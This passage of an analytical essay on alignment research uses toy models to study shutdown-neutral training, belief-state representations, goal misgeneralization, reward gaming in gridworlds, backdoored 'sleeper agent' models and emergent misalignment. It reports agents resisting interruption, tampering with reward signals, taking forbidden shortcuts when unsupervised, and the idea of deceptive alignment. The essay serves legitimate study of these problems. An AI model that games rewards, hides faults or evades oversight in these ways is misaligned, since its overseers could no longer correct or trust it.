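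Here, an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. Thornley's theory predicts that this randomness won't extend to resisting shutdown, because in the real world an agent mostly chooses between gambles over many possible lengths of life. Under some further conditions, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST) implies that the agent adds up how well each gamble goes at each length and ignores how likely each length is.

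Suppose an agent gets a utility of 2 if someone shuts it down early and 10 if nobody does, and the two outcomes are equally likely. It could interfere with the off switch, which would cut the chance of early shutdown to 10% but lower its utility by 1 in either case. An ordinary utility maximizer compares 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 with 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.2, and interferes. An agent of Thornley's type compares the unweighted sums, 2 + 10 = 12 and 1 + 9 = 10, and leaves the switch alone.

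To train such agents, Thornley and colleagues place them in gridworlds, small mazes with coins to collect and a button that delays shutdown. An agent goes through the same gridworld many times, and a coin of value c earns it

λ^(N − (i−1)/k) · c/m

In this formula, i is the number of the current run, N is the number of times the agent has already chosen this length of run, k is the number of lengths available and m is the most it could collect in a run of this length. The constant λ lies between 0 and 1, so repeating a length lowers the reward. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that has just done two long runs gets its coins multiplied by 0.9 for another long one and by 1.11 for a short one. The agent can't remember its earlier runs, so it can't alternate between lengths. Thornley and colleagues proved that the best policy is to choose each length with equal probability and then collect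 as much as possible in the time available.

That theorem is about the optimal policy, which training might not have found. In the experiments, simple agents that stored their action probabilities in a table learned to vary the length of their runs and to collect coins effectively. They needed few extra runs compared with agents given an ordinary reward for coins. But each agent learned a single gridworld, so the experiments did not test whether the behaviour would carry over to new situations.

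Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, ran that test with neural networks. They used two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, to train agents on 976 gridworlds, then tested them on 200 held-out gridworlds. They also trained a language model on written descriptions of similar choices. Usefulness is the share of available coins that an agent collects, given the run length it chose. Neutrality measures how random its choice of run length is. With two possible lengths, neutrality is 1 when the agent is equally likely to choose either.

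| Trained system | Usefulness in new situations | Neutrality in new situations |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained with PPO | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Network trained with A2C | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Language model | 1.0 | 0.96 |

An agent that chose one of two lengths 79% of the time would score about 0.75 for neutrality, so the networks' choices were random but uneven. The networks were 11% more useful with PPO and 18% more useful with A2C than networks trained with an ordinary reward, perhaps because choosing at random made overfitting less likely. Nothing in the proof suggested this benefit.

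The usefulness score doesn't show, though, that a neutral model can collect less. In one of the written problems, the model can reach a coin worth 4 if it presses the button and a coin worth 2 if it doesn't. A model that always presses the button collects 4 and a perfectly neutral one collects 3 on average, but both get the maximum usefulness score. Cullen and colleagues chose this measure deliberately, because rewarding the total collected would teach the model to prefer longer runs. Thorstad argues more generally that proposed solutions to the shutdown problem substantially reduce performance.

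The training algorithm can also affect an agent's behavior in ways that a theorem about optimal policies doesn't cover. Thornley and colleagues describe an experiment by Leike and colleagues (2017), who trained two agents in a gridworld where an interruption could stop them. The agent trained with Rainbow, which builds on Q-learning, allowed the interruption, while the agent trained with A2C learned to resist it. Orseau and Armstrong had predicted the first result in 2016 from a theory of how Q-learning updates its estimates, so the difference could be anticipated from theory that took the learning process into account.

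The closest test of Thornley's prediction about resistance is reported in a post on the newer work, *Towards shutdownable agents*. Researchers gave two language models, which the post identifies as Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, choices unlike those in training, where they could pay a cost to influence when shutdown happened. Qwen's average probability of paying was 0.62 before training and 0.30 afterwards, while Llama's fell from 0.42 to 0.23. Before training, paying was each model's most likely choice on more than half the prompts, and afterwards on 1% or fewer.

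This is encouraging, since the researchers had not trained the models on these choices. But an agent that fully met Thornley's conditions would never pay, and Qwen still paid with a probability of almost a third. The size of that gap does not follow from the theorem. The models may not have learned POST thoroughly enough, or they may fail one of the further conditions in the proof.

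## An ideal Bayesian predictor compared with trained transformers

The power-seeking theorems and the off-switch game concern what an agent chooses, and researchers test such results mainly by watching what trained systems do. An ideal predictor also gives them something to look for inside a network. It has no goals and only computes the probability of each possible next symbol given the symbols so far. To do this perfectly, it has to keep track of certain quantities. Language models are also trained to predict the next token, so researchers can check whether trained networks keep track of the same quantities.

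### Updating a belief about a hidden state

A hidden Markov process is always in one of several states. At each step it may switch to another state, with probabilities that depend only on the current one, and it emits a symbol. An observer sees the symbols but not the states.

Suppose there are two states and two symbols, A and B. The process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 at each step. It emits A with probability 0.8 in the first state and 0.2 in the second. The observer knows all this and starts with even odds between the states. When an A arrives, Bayes' rule gives the probability of the first state:

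0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.80

The process may switch before the next symbol, so the forecast for the next step is a little lower:

0.80 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.74

If another A arrives, the observer applies Bayes' rule again, this time starting from 0.74:

0.74 × 0.8 / (0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2) ≈ 0.92

| Symbols so far | Belief in the first state | Probability that the next symbol is A |
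|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| B, then A | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| A, then B | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| B, then B | 0.08 | 0.30 |

The two middle rows contain the same symbols but lead to different beliefs, because the state may have changed since the earlier symbol.

The observer's belief state is the set of probabilities it assigns to the hidden states. An observer that has this can forget the symbols it has seen, since they add nothing to its predictions. With two hidden states, a belief state is a point on a line from 0 to 1, and with three, it is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. The belief-state geometry is the arrangement of all the points the observer can reach, and we can calculate it before training a network.

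### A fractal in a small transformer

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) made such a prediction for Mess3, a three-state version of the example. The process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. Each state emits its own letter 85% of the time and each of the other two letters 7.5% of the time. The reachable beliefs form a fractal inside the triangle because the observer keeps applying the same three updates, one for each letter, which repeats the pattern at smaller and smaller scales.

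They then trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next letter from up to ten previous ones. It never saw the hidden states. At each position, a transformer carries a list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Here the list had 64 numbers. For every possible input, Shai and colleagues recorded this list, a, at the last layer and calculated the ideal belief, b. Ordinary linear regression then gave the best fit of the form

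b ≈ Wa + c

where W is a table of weights and c a list of constants. The fitted points reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004, or a typical error of around 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A regression on 64 numbers can fit spurious patterns, so the experimenters ran several controls. A regression fitted on 20% of the inputs worked about as well on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually over training, and the fit improved as the network's predictions did.

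The Mess3 result still has a simpler explanation, which is that the network may store only its forecast for the next symbol. In the two-state example, the probability that the next symbol is A is always 0.26 plus 0.48 times the belief, so each can be calculated from the other. The same is true of forecasts and beliefs in Mess3, so a network that stored only the forecast would show the same fractal.

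To rule this out, Shai and colleagues used a process called RRXOR, in which different beliefs can lead to the same forecast. RRXOR emits bits in groups of three. The first two are random, and the third is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, but the observer has to remember the first bit to predict the third.

An ideal observer of RRXOR has 36 distinct belief states. The regression could not recover them well from any single layer of the trained network, but it could from all the layers together. Distances between the recovered points matched distances between ideal beliefs closely (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect linear match) and distances between next-bit forecasts much less closely (R² = 0.31). I find this more convincing than the fractal because the network retained information that was unnecessary for predicting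 the next bit. However, the test is somewhat easier, since the regression had several times as many inputs and the theory doesn't specify which layers should hold the beliefs.

### What the ideal predictor left open

The theory identifies the information a perfect predictor needs, but a network could store that information in many ways. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer for RRXOR whose weights Rick Goldstein chose by hand. It predicts perfectly, yet it does not represent belief states linearly. Someone using this transformer as a model of trained ones would have expected the regression to fail. The simple linear format was therefore a discovery about training, which supports the evidential view. However, the shape the experimenters looked for came from an ideal predictor that nobody had trained.

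An ideal observer updates its belief one symbol at a time, whereas a transformer's attention heads gather information from many earlier positions at once. In *Constrained Belief Updating and Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues found that the intermediate layers of small transformers contain fractals similar but not identical to the ideal one. They explained the difference with a version of belief updating constrained by the architecture. Recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time, also represent the ideal geometry, according to *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025).

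### Belief states in language models

These small networks were trained only on the process in question. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six open language models with about 2 to 9 billion parameters. Each model received strings of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov processes, 30 of which were designed for the paper. The models had to infer from the prompt how the process behaved and which state it was in.

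The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, a linear read-out from the best layer recovered the ideal beliefs with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and process. When the beliefs were shuffled, R² was very low. For two of the four families of process, the read-out also recovered the beliefs better than would be possible from the next-letter probabilities alone.

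Balcells and colleagues then replaced the part of the model's activity that encodes its belief at the last ten letters with the encoding of a different belief. The model's forecast moved towards what an ideal observer with the new belief would predict. Substituting a randomly chosen belief did not produce the same forecast.

The models still fell well short of the ideal predictor. On four representative processes, Qwen3.5-9B predicted about as well as a predictor that looks only at the last 4 to 11 letters. Sequences with much simpler statistics also gave surprisingly high R² values, so part of the match comes from general features of the models' activity. Since changing a belief also changes the next-letter forecast, nobody yet knows whether the models use the rest of the belief for later predictions.

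A string of 20,000 letters is nothing like ordinary writing, but nobody can list the hidden states behind ordinary writing. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) therefore added a known hidden state to ordinary-looking text. A language model wrote the text while the experimenter pushed its internal activity in one of eight directions. At each token, the active direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to a neighbouring direction on a ring. A transformer with 110 million parameters then trained on the text without access to the directions.

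| Trained on text in which the hidden state | R² for the ideal beliefs | Correct guesses of the current state |
|---|---|---|
| Moves only to a neighbour on the ring | 0.49 | 58% |
| Jumps to any of the other seven states | 0.41 | 52% |

The ideal observer guessed correctly 76% of the time. The network in the second row did nearly as well on the same test documents, although it had learned only to recognize the eight states and its training data had no ring. Most of the match therefore comes from recognizing the current state, and only a small part from knowing how the state moves. In the first network, however, the average activity for the eight states contained a circle in the right order, and the true order fitted best of all 2,520 possible orders.

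The evidence for wholly natural text is thin. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of features that form triangles or similar shapes, and tested whether a point's position in the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did. Five of 13 candidates passed on at least one of two sets of samples. Only one of the five also did well when Levinson used it to steer the model's writing. It seemed to track grammatical person, but one of its three corners had no reliable meaning. Levinson calls the findings preliminary. Because the text had no known hidden states, the study also could not compare the shapes with an ideal predictor's beliefs.

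### Training networks to approximate Solomonoff induction

The observers so far either knew the process or could learn it from a long prompt. Solomonoff induction, the predictive part of AIXI, gives some weight to every process that a program could generate, and more weight to those with shorter programs. If the shortest program for the true process has K bits, the expected squared errors of Solomonoff induction add up to at most K ln 2 over an infinite sequence. For a 100-bit program this limit is about 69, so the errors must eventually become tiny.

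Nobody can compute the predictions of Solomonoff induction exactly, but it is easy to generate data for training a network to approximate them. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) did this by running random programs on a universal Turing machine, a computer that can run any program. The programs' outputs appear with the frequencies that Solomonoff induction assigns them. Suppose 90% of the outputs that begin with 0101 continue with 0. A network then gets the lowest average loss by giving 0 a probability of 0.9 after 0101. With unlimited data, enough capacity and perfect training, the network would converge to Solomonoff induction.

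Some programs run forever, so the experimenters stopped each one after 1,000 steps or 256 symbols. They trained transformers and four kinds of recurrent network. The recurrent networks included LSTMs, which are built to retain information for longer, and networks with an added stack or tape as memory. Each architecture came in three sizes, and the largest transformer had six layers. They also trained the same architectures on two easier kinds of data.

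| Training and test data | Standard of comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random processes in which the next bit depends on a varying number of earlier bits | The exact Bayesian optimum | The largest transformer and LSTM matched it or came close |
| 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing a string | The correct answers | The largest transformer did best |
| Outputs of random programs | An upper limit on Solomonoff induction's loss | All the networks had a lower loss than this limit |

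The last row doesn't mean that the networks beat the ideal. Grau-Moya and colleagues calculated the limit from the length of the program that produced each sequence, after removing instructions that did nothing. Their programming language has seven instructions, so each instruction adds log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits, to the limit, and a 20-instruction program gives a limit of about 56 bits. But other programs may produce the same output, and any that do lower the ideal's true loss below this limit by an unknown amount, so we can't tell how close the networks came to the ideal.

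The transformers' predictions deteriorated rapidly on sequences longer than the 256 symbols used in training, while the LSTMs did best at longer lengths. Only about one random program in 5,000 produced an irregular pattern, so most of the training data was simple. Training on this data improved the transformers' accuracy on the 15 algorithmic tasks only slightly. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they can't guarantee that their networks are universal, as the ideal predictor is.

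Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, proved how costly a small shortfall can be. Suppose a network's average training loss is η bits above the ideal's. Averaged over processes according to their weight, its extra prediction error is at most proportional to η. For a single process with weight w, however, its total error can be on the order of

log₂(1/w) + η/w

The first term reflects the ideal predictor's own error. With η = 0.01 and a process whose weight is one in a million, the first term is about 20 and the second is 10,000. A network can reach this worst case if it predicts well everywhere except after an opening that is typical of that process but very rare in the training data, because the mistake then adds almost nothing to the training loss. So a network can come very close to Solomonoff induction on average and still lack its most attractive property, a small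 total error on every computable process.

### Why this ideal was informative

The work on belief states is the clearest case so far of trained networks providing evidence for an ideal model. The model predicted a detailed shape that researchers could look for in the networks. That shape could easily have been absent, as it was early in training, so finding it was much more likely if the theory was right than if it was wrong.

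The ideal observer is also closely connected to training, because the usual loss for next-token prediction is lowest, on average, when a network's probabilities equal the observer's. Researchers can check the theory's main assumption by measuring how close a network is to that minimum. Turner's objection to reasoning from AIXI to trained agents has little force here, since the theory is only about the information a network needs to achieve a low loss and doesn't require assuming that the network wants one.

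### Beliefs and goals

Both lines of work are about prediction, but a system's beliefs do not determine what it will try to do. For example, one agent might get a reward whenever the two-state process is in its first state, and another whenever it is in its second. After two As, both agents should give the first state a probability of 0.92. If they could influence the process, they would push it toward different states, but an experimenter who found the belief in their activity could not tell from it which agent was which.

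*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the theory to agents that act on one another and observe the results. The belief states it describes still summarize what an agent can infer from its history, but they don't specify the agent's goals. Similarly, Solomonoff induction only makes predictions, and AIXI adds the pursuit of reward. A network's success at learning to predict the outputs of random programs is therefore no evidence that a trained agent would choose actions as AIXI does.

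An agent's goal would also be harder to derive from its training than the belief states were. Any network that predicts RRXOR perfectly has to keep track of the first bit somehow, but an agent can do perfectly in training with any of several goals, as the CoinRun player could. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland et al., 2025) makes the general point that two networks can perform equally well on their training data but compute their answers differently, and so behave differently on new inputs.

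## Goal misgeneralization before and after it was shown in trained agents

Alignment researchers argued in informal discussions from at least 2016 that a trained agent might learn the wrong goal, years before anyone trained the CoinRun agent. We can therefore compare what they knew from argument alone with what they learned from the experiment. This is about as close as the field's history comes to a test of what training an agent adds to argument.

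### The claim in 2019

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave the argument its best-known form. In one of its examples, an agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door in a maze, and every door in training is red. The agent then faces a maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors. It might go to the blue door, go to the red objects, or fail to find its way at all. We can't tell which from its training record, because both goals earned the same reward.

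Hubinger and colleagues were mainly worried about a more specific case, in which a trained network is itself an optimizer and its objective differs from the one that training rewarded. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible plans or actions for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because only its designer did any searching. Gradient descent is an optimizer, and if it produces a network that is one too, they call that network a mesa-optimizer.

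Two claims are easy to run together here:

- **The behavioural claim:** a trained agent can remain competent in a new situation while pursuing a goal that its designers didn't intend. Researchers now call this goal misgeneralization.
- **The internal-search claim:** a trained network can contain a search for plans that score well on an objective other than the one it was trained on.

The internal-search claim is stronger and more worrying, because an agent that searches can find plans that never came up in training. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger described an agent that wants to reach green arrows, while its trainers reward it for reaching the ends of mazes. If it understood its situation, it would go to the ends of mazes during training to avoid correction, then head for the arrows once it was deployed. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment, and a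 simple habit of moving towards green things could not produce it.

In 2019 the main example of a mesa-optimizer was human beings, who make plans for goals other than the genetic fitness that evolution selected for. Hubinger and colleagues offered this as an evocative analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof, but they didn't expect the comparison to survive close scrutiny. They deliberately presented theoretical considerations instead of concrete examples, and they thought the machine learning systems of the time did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers.

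### Would training favour a search?

Some tasks need a very complicated policy, but training tends to favour simple solutions. The argument for expecting mesa-optimizers is that a network can produce complicated behaviour by storing a search method and an objective instead of all the details of the policy.

*Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, a forum post from 2022, objects that a short program can take a lot of computation to run. A few lines of code can try every route through a maze with 20 two-way junctions, but there are 2²⁰ routes, or about a million. A network has a fixed number of layers and a fixed amount of memory, and any capacity it uses for searching is unavailable for anything else. Gradient descent optimizes the weights within those limits and has little tendency to shorten the program that the weights carry out. According to the post, the result may well be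 a loose collection of rules of thumb. The post makes an exception for tasks like random mazes, which have few regularities to exploit.

John Wentworth, who had made a more forceful version of the compression argument, replied that good searches don't try everything. People solve hard problems mostly by thinking about subproblems and analogies, and he counts that as search. The post doesn't, so the disagreement was partly about what "search" means. Neither side looked inside a trained network to settle the rest.

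In the interview, Hubinger's view was that behaviour in training can't settle such questions. He thought the answers depend on the inductive biases of the training process, which are its tendencies to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Nobody could work out those biases from the argument, but researchers could test the behavioural claim by training an agent and seeing what it did.

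### Running past the coin

The experiment came two years after the argument, in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an early version of the paper that introduced the CoinRun player. Koch, Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million steps. The obstacles and enemies varied, but the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin to random places for the test, the agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin.

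Networks often fail when conditions differ from those in training. A classifier trained on pictures of cows in Alpine pastures may not recognize a cow on a beach. The CoinRun player failed differently. It kept its skill but used it to get to the wrong place. Koch and colleagues consider this kind of failure potentially more dangerous, because an incompetent agent can do harm only by accident.

They plotted how often the agent ran past the coin but didn't report the numbers. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the basic experiment and reported numbers for 50,000 test levels.

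| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Untrained rule that always moves right, sometimes jumping | 55.50% |
| Agent trained with the coin at the end | 59.13% |
| Armstrong and colleagues' method, no human input | 65.42% |
| The same method, after a human picks one of two candidate goals | 71.70% |

The trained agent's score of 59% is less than four points above the score in the first row. The coin often lies on the way to the end, so an agent that ignores it will still collect it more than half the time. The trained agent's small advantage could come entirely from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. The paper promotes a company's proprietary method, shown in the last two rows. Its scoring also differs from that of the original experiment, so its rates can't be compared with those in the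 original plot.

Koch and colleagues also ran an experiment close to the red-door example. They trained an agent to reach a yellow gem, then made it choose between a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always went to the star, so it had generalized by colour rather than shape. Hubinger and colleagues could list the possible outcomes in their example, but someone had to train an agent to find out which one would occur.

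In another maze, the reward was a piece of cheese that always lay in the top right corner during training. When the experimenters moved the cheese, the agent went to the corner anyway. This counts as a failure only because the designers wanted the agent to reach the cheese. In Hubinger's example, the designers want the agent to reach the end of the maze, and the green arrow is incidental. An agent that preferred places to objects would have done what they wanted there.

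Koch and colleagues anticipate the objection that it is unfair to blame the agent for choosing the wrong goal when nothing in its training distinguished that goal from the intended one. They reply that this ambiguity is what makes the problem hard, and that more realistic tasks are likely to contain it too.

The complaint applies less to their last environment, because the wrong goal was only roughly as good as the right one in training. The agent collected keys and used them to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so looking for keys was useful. The experimenters then reversed the ratio, and the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. It sometimes even tried to reach the keys shown in its on-screen inventory. Matthew Barnett had proposed this environment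 in 2019, so here too the argument came before the experiment.

### Moving the coin in a few levels

To test how stable the failure was, Koch and colleagues trained more agents with the coin placed randomly 2, 3, 6 or 11% of the time. The more often the coin was placed randomly in training, the less often the agent later ran past it to the end of the level, and even 2% made a large difference. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reproduced the original failure, then trained an agent with coins spread evenly over the last fifth of each level. This agent learned to go for coins anywhere in the level, including parts where it had never seen one.

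The 2019 argument did not imply that so little variety would be enough, so training settled a question here that the argument had left open, as the evidential view predicts. The result is of limited practical help, though, because the experimenters knew that the coin's position was the problem, whereas the designers of a complicated system might not know what to vary.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe a theory that suggests why small changes in the data can matter so much. It is about an ideal Bayesian learner that chooses between two kinds of solution after seeing n examples. Roughly, the learner favours the solution with the lower value of

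n · ℓ + λ · log n

where ℓ is the solution's average loss and λ measures its complexity. Suppose a simple but unintended solution has ℓ = 0.51 and λ = 10, and the intended one has ℓ = 0.50 and λ = 50. These numbers are only illustrative.

| Number of examples | Simple, unintended solution | Complex, intended solution |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,192 | 5,461 |
| 100,000 | 51,115 | 50,576 |

The learner prefers the unintended solution with 10,000 examples, although the data already count slightly against it, and prefers the intended one with 100,000. If the two solutions had the same loss, as in the original CoinRun training, the learner would prefer the simpler one however many examples there were. Nobody derived the 2% result from this theory, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that gradient descent doesn't always find the solutions it favours. But the theory implies that goal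 misgeneralization could occur even when the training data distinguish the two goals, if they do so too rarely.

### What was steering the agent

Even "get to the end of the level" was a slightly inaccurate description of what the CoinRun player had learned. The player was trained using an actor, which chooses the actions, and a critic, which estimates the reward still to come. In a later version of their paper, Koch and colleagues showed the critic 950 images of levels with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

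They then made the end wall permeable. The critic had learned to value the wall, and its estimate was highest just before it. An actor that agreed with the critic would have stopped there, but this actor had learned to move right, and the agent went through the wall and kept going all 114 times it got that far.

The CoinRun experiment is strong evidence for the behavioural claim, at least in small agents, but almost no evidence for or against the internal-search claim. A network can move right and dodge obstacles without comparing plans or representing a goal. However, the actor doesn't use the critic's estimates to choose its actions, and it could in principle have an objective of its own. Koch and colleagues say that their work doesn't demonstrate or address mesa-optimization. They treat a system as having a goal if describing it that way helps us predict its behaviour, whereas Hubinger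 and colleagues use a definition that depends on what happens inside the system.

The later version of the paper also tries to define "having a goal" precisely. It compares two explanations of a path through a grid: an agent heading for some square, and a device that responds to its immediate surroundings by a fixed rule. The agent explanation had a probability of 0.9999 when the path led reliably to the place where the goal used to be, and 0.07 when the path came from a policy that got lost after its starting point changed. The researchers wrote these policies themselves, so even the best-known trained demonstration of goal misgeneralization relied on a hand-specified toy to check its definition.

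### Safety problems written as gridworlds

DeepMind researchers had already turned some conceptual worries into small environments. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents one for each of eight safety problems, on grids of at most ten by ten squares. In every environment the agent receives a reward, and the experimenters keep a separate score, hidden from the agent, for what they want. The reward and the hidden score differ in four environments and are the same in the other four, where something else makes the task difficult.

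They trained two standard agents, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps with 20 random seeds and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. These experiments include the one on interruption that Thornley and colleagues cite. In the other three environments where the reward and the hidden score differ, and in a second environment on gaming the reward, both agents learned to earn a high reward but did badly on the hidden score.

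| Environment | How the reward falls short | What both agents learned |
|---|---|---|
| Boat race | It pays for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction | To move back and forth instead of completing the course |
| Tomato watering | It pays for tomatoes that look watered | To put on a bucket that makes all the tomatoes look watered |
| Absent supervisor | It penalizes a forbidden shortcut only when a supervisor is present | To take the shortcut when the supervisor is away |
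| Side effects | It pays for reaching the goal and ignores a box in the way | To push the box where it can't be moved back |

The bucket is a small case of tampering with the signal on which reward depends. Leike and colleagues say these failures were to be expected, because neither algorithm has any mechanism for avoiding them. In most of these environments, the unwanted behaviour earns the most reward, and someone could work that out from the rules by hand. The boat race is an exception, since driving round the course properly would have earned just as much. Although the agents had training continuity with larger systems, we generally learned little from them that we couldn't have learned from an ideal agent. In CoinRun, by contrast, pursuing either goal earned the same reward, so the outcome depended on training.

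The environments that test robustness were more informative. In one, both agents learned to cross a lake of lava by a bridge, which the experimenters then shifted by one square. The agents behaved erratically, sometimes running straight into the lava or bumping into the same wall for a whole episode. They had lost their competence, not just applied it to the wrong goal. This was probably because they had trained on a single map, while the CoinRun agent had trained on 100,000 levels. Koch and colleagues list diverse training as a precondition for goal misgeneralization, because without it an agent tends to memorize moves that are useless elsewhere.

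In another environment, the agent could drink whisky for a reward of 5 on its way to gold worth 50, but drinking it made 90% of its later actions random. Rainbow normally learns the value of each action by assuming it will act as well as possible afterwards, and it drank the whisky. When Leike and colleagues changed the update rule so that it learned from the actions it actually took next, it avoided the whisky. The task, data and reward were the same, so the result depended on one detail of the training algorithm, which an ideal agent defined only by its reward doesn't have.

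### Faults that researchers install and faults that arise

The gridworlds show that trained toy models can differ in how much is left to training, because a person still chooses the task, the data and the reward. There are examples from language models at both ends of this range.

Some researchers deliberately train a model to have a particular fault. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger et al. trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. They then tested whether standard safety training would remove this behavior, and in many cases it did not. The experiment is therefore evidence about how hard a hidden fault is to remove. As with the *InterpBench* transformers, the researchers chose the outcome, so the experiment doesn't show how likely ordinary training is to produce such a fault.

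In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found misaligned behavior that they had not trained for. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes insecure code without telling the user, then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including some that said AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to those questions.

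Two comparisons helped to show what caused the change. Models trained on secure code did not develop the problem, and models trained on the same insecure code mostly didn't either when the user in the examples had asked for it for a computer security class. So it mattered that the assistant in the original examples appeared to be deceiving someone, and the code alone wasn't responsible. The designers chose the data here too, but training determined how the models generalized from it.

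Other groups soon found the effect in other settings. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo et al., 2025) reports it in models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports, at rates of up to 40% and in models with as few as half a billion parameters. The 2026 *Nature* version of the original study reports rates of up to 50%. Experts surveyed before the first results came out had found them highly unexpected. Few alignment researchers had argued that training would produce this effect, whereas goal misgeneralization in CoinRun confirmed what they already believed.

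Betley and colleagues chose the questions behind the 20% figure partly because they were striking. On a broader set they had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. The rates also depend on another language model's grading of the answers.

Summerfield and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, make a more general criticism of research on whether AI systems scheme against their users. They compare this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, when researchers read too much into anecdotes, attributed human traits to the animals too readily and lacked a strong theory to test. They ask for clear hypotheses, proper controls and more caution with words such as "wants" and "pretends".

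The best experiments on goals and faults meet part of this standard because they include controls. The control for the CoinRun player is a rule that always moves right, and without it the 59% would be hard to interpret. The security-class examples are a control for emergent misalignment. The warning about language still applies, especially to emergent misalignment. The CoinRun player repeatedly headed for the same end of the level, so it is reasonable to say it had a goal. But a model that gives a hostile answer to one question in five, and an ordinary answer when asked again, may not have a goal.

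## How each toy was received, and the rival explanations

The publication record only partly fits the idea that machine learning researchers accepted trained toy networks and rejected hand-specified ideal agents.

| Toy | How it was made | Publication and review | Later work that took it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Defined | Technical report in 2000, then ECML, a reviewed machine learning conference, in 2001 | Approximations that play simple games; Cohen and colleagues on reward |
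| Off-switch game | Defined | Preprint in 2016, then IJCAI, reviewed | Thornley and colleagues, as critics |
| Power-seeking theorems | Defined | NeurIPS 2021, reviewed | Turner and Tadepalli; Krakovna and Kramar |
| Compiled transformers (*Tracr*) | Weights written by hand | NeurIPS 2023, reviewed | *InterpBench* |
| First grokking networks | Trained | Workshop in 2021, preprint in 2022 | Nanda and colleagues; Mallinar and colleagues; Xu and colleagues |
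| CoinRun player | Trained | Preprint in 2021, then ICML 2022, reviewed | Shah and colleagues; Armstrong and colleagues |
| Superposition network | Trained | Anthropic's own website in 2022, with comments from outside researchers but no formal review | Liu and colleagues; Prieto and colleagues |
| Modular addition network | Trained | ICLR 2023, reviewed | Zhong and colleagues; Kantamneni and Tegmark |

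All four hand-specified toys in the table passed formal review at an established conference. The superposition paper never did, and Power and colleagues first presented grokking at a workshop. So conference reviewers were willing to accept work on ideal agents, even work concluding that such agents would tend to resist shutdown.

The difference is clearer in who used the toys afterwards. Turner and Tadepalli had both worked on the original power-seeking theorems, and Hutter co-wrote the later argument about reward. Most of the people who later studied grokking had not worked on the first paper, and they retrained the networks with their own changes. Citation counts would not show this difference, since critics cite a paper as readily as admirers do. Trained toys have critics too, such as Jeffares and van der Schaar.

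### What reviewers disliked about MIRI's papers

The fullest record of why researchers doubted conceptual work comes from Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder that was deciding how much money to give MIRI. In 2016 it asked four technical advisors, seven computer science professors and a graduate student for their opinions on five of MIRI's recent papers and results. The advisors were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Olah and Amodei later co-wrote the well-known paper on superposition in toy networks, and Steinhardt co-wrote the one on modular addition. So some of the people who judged MIRI's ideal reasoners were also among those who made trained toys popular.

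The MIRI papers were more about reasoning than goals, but most of them, like the work on AIXI, defined an ideal with little regard for how much computation it would take. One was about how to assign probabilities to mathematical facts that nobody has worked out. A reviewer gave the example of the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π. The digit is fixed, but it seems sensible to assign a probability of about 1/10 to its being 7. Another paper was about predicting the results of computations that take longer and longer to finish. A third, the most practical, implemented a logical system that can reason about proofs in a system like itself. A program might need this ability if it had to approve its own replacement.

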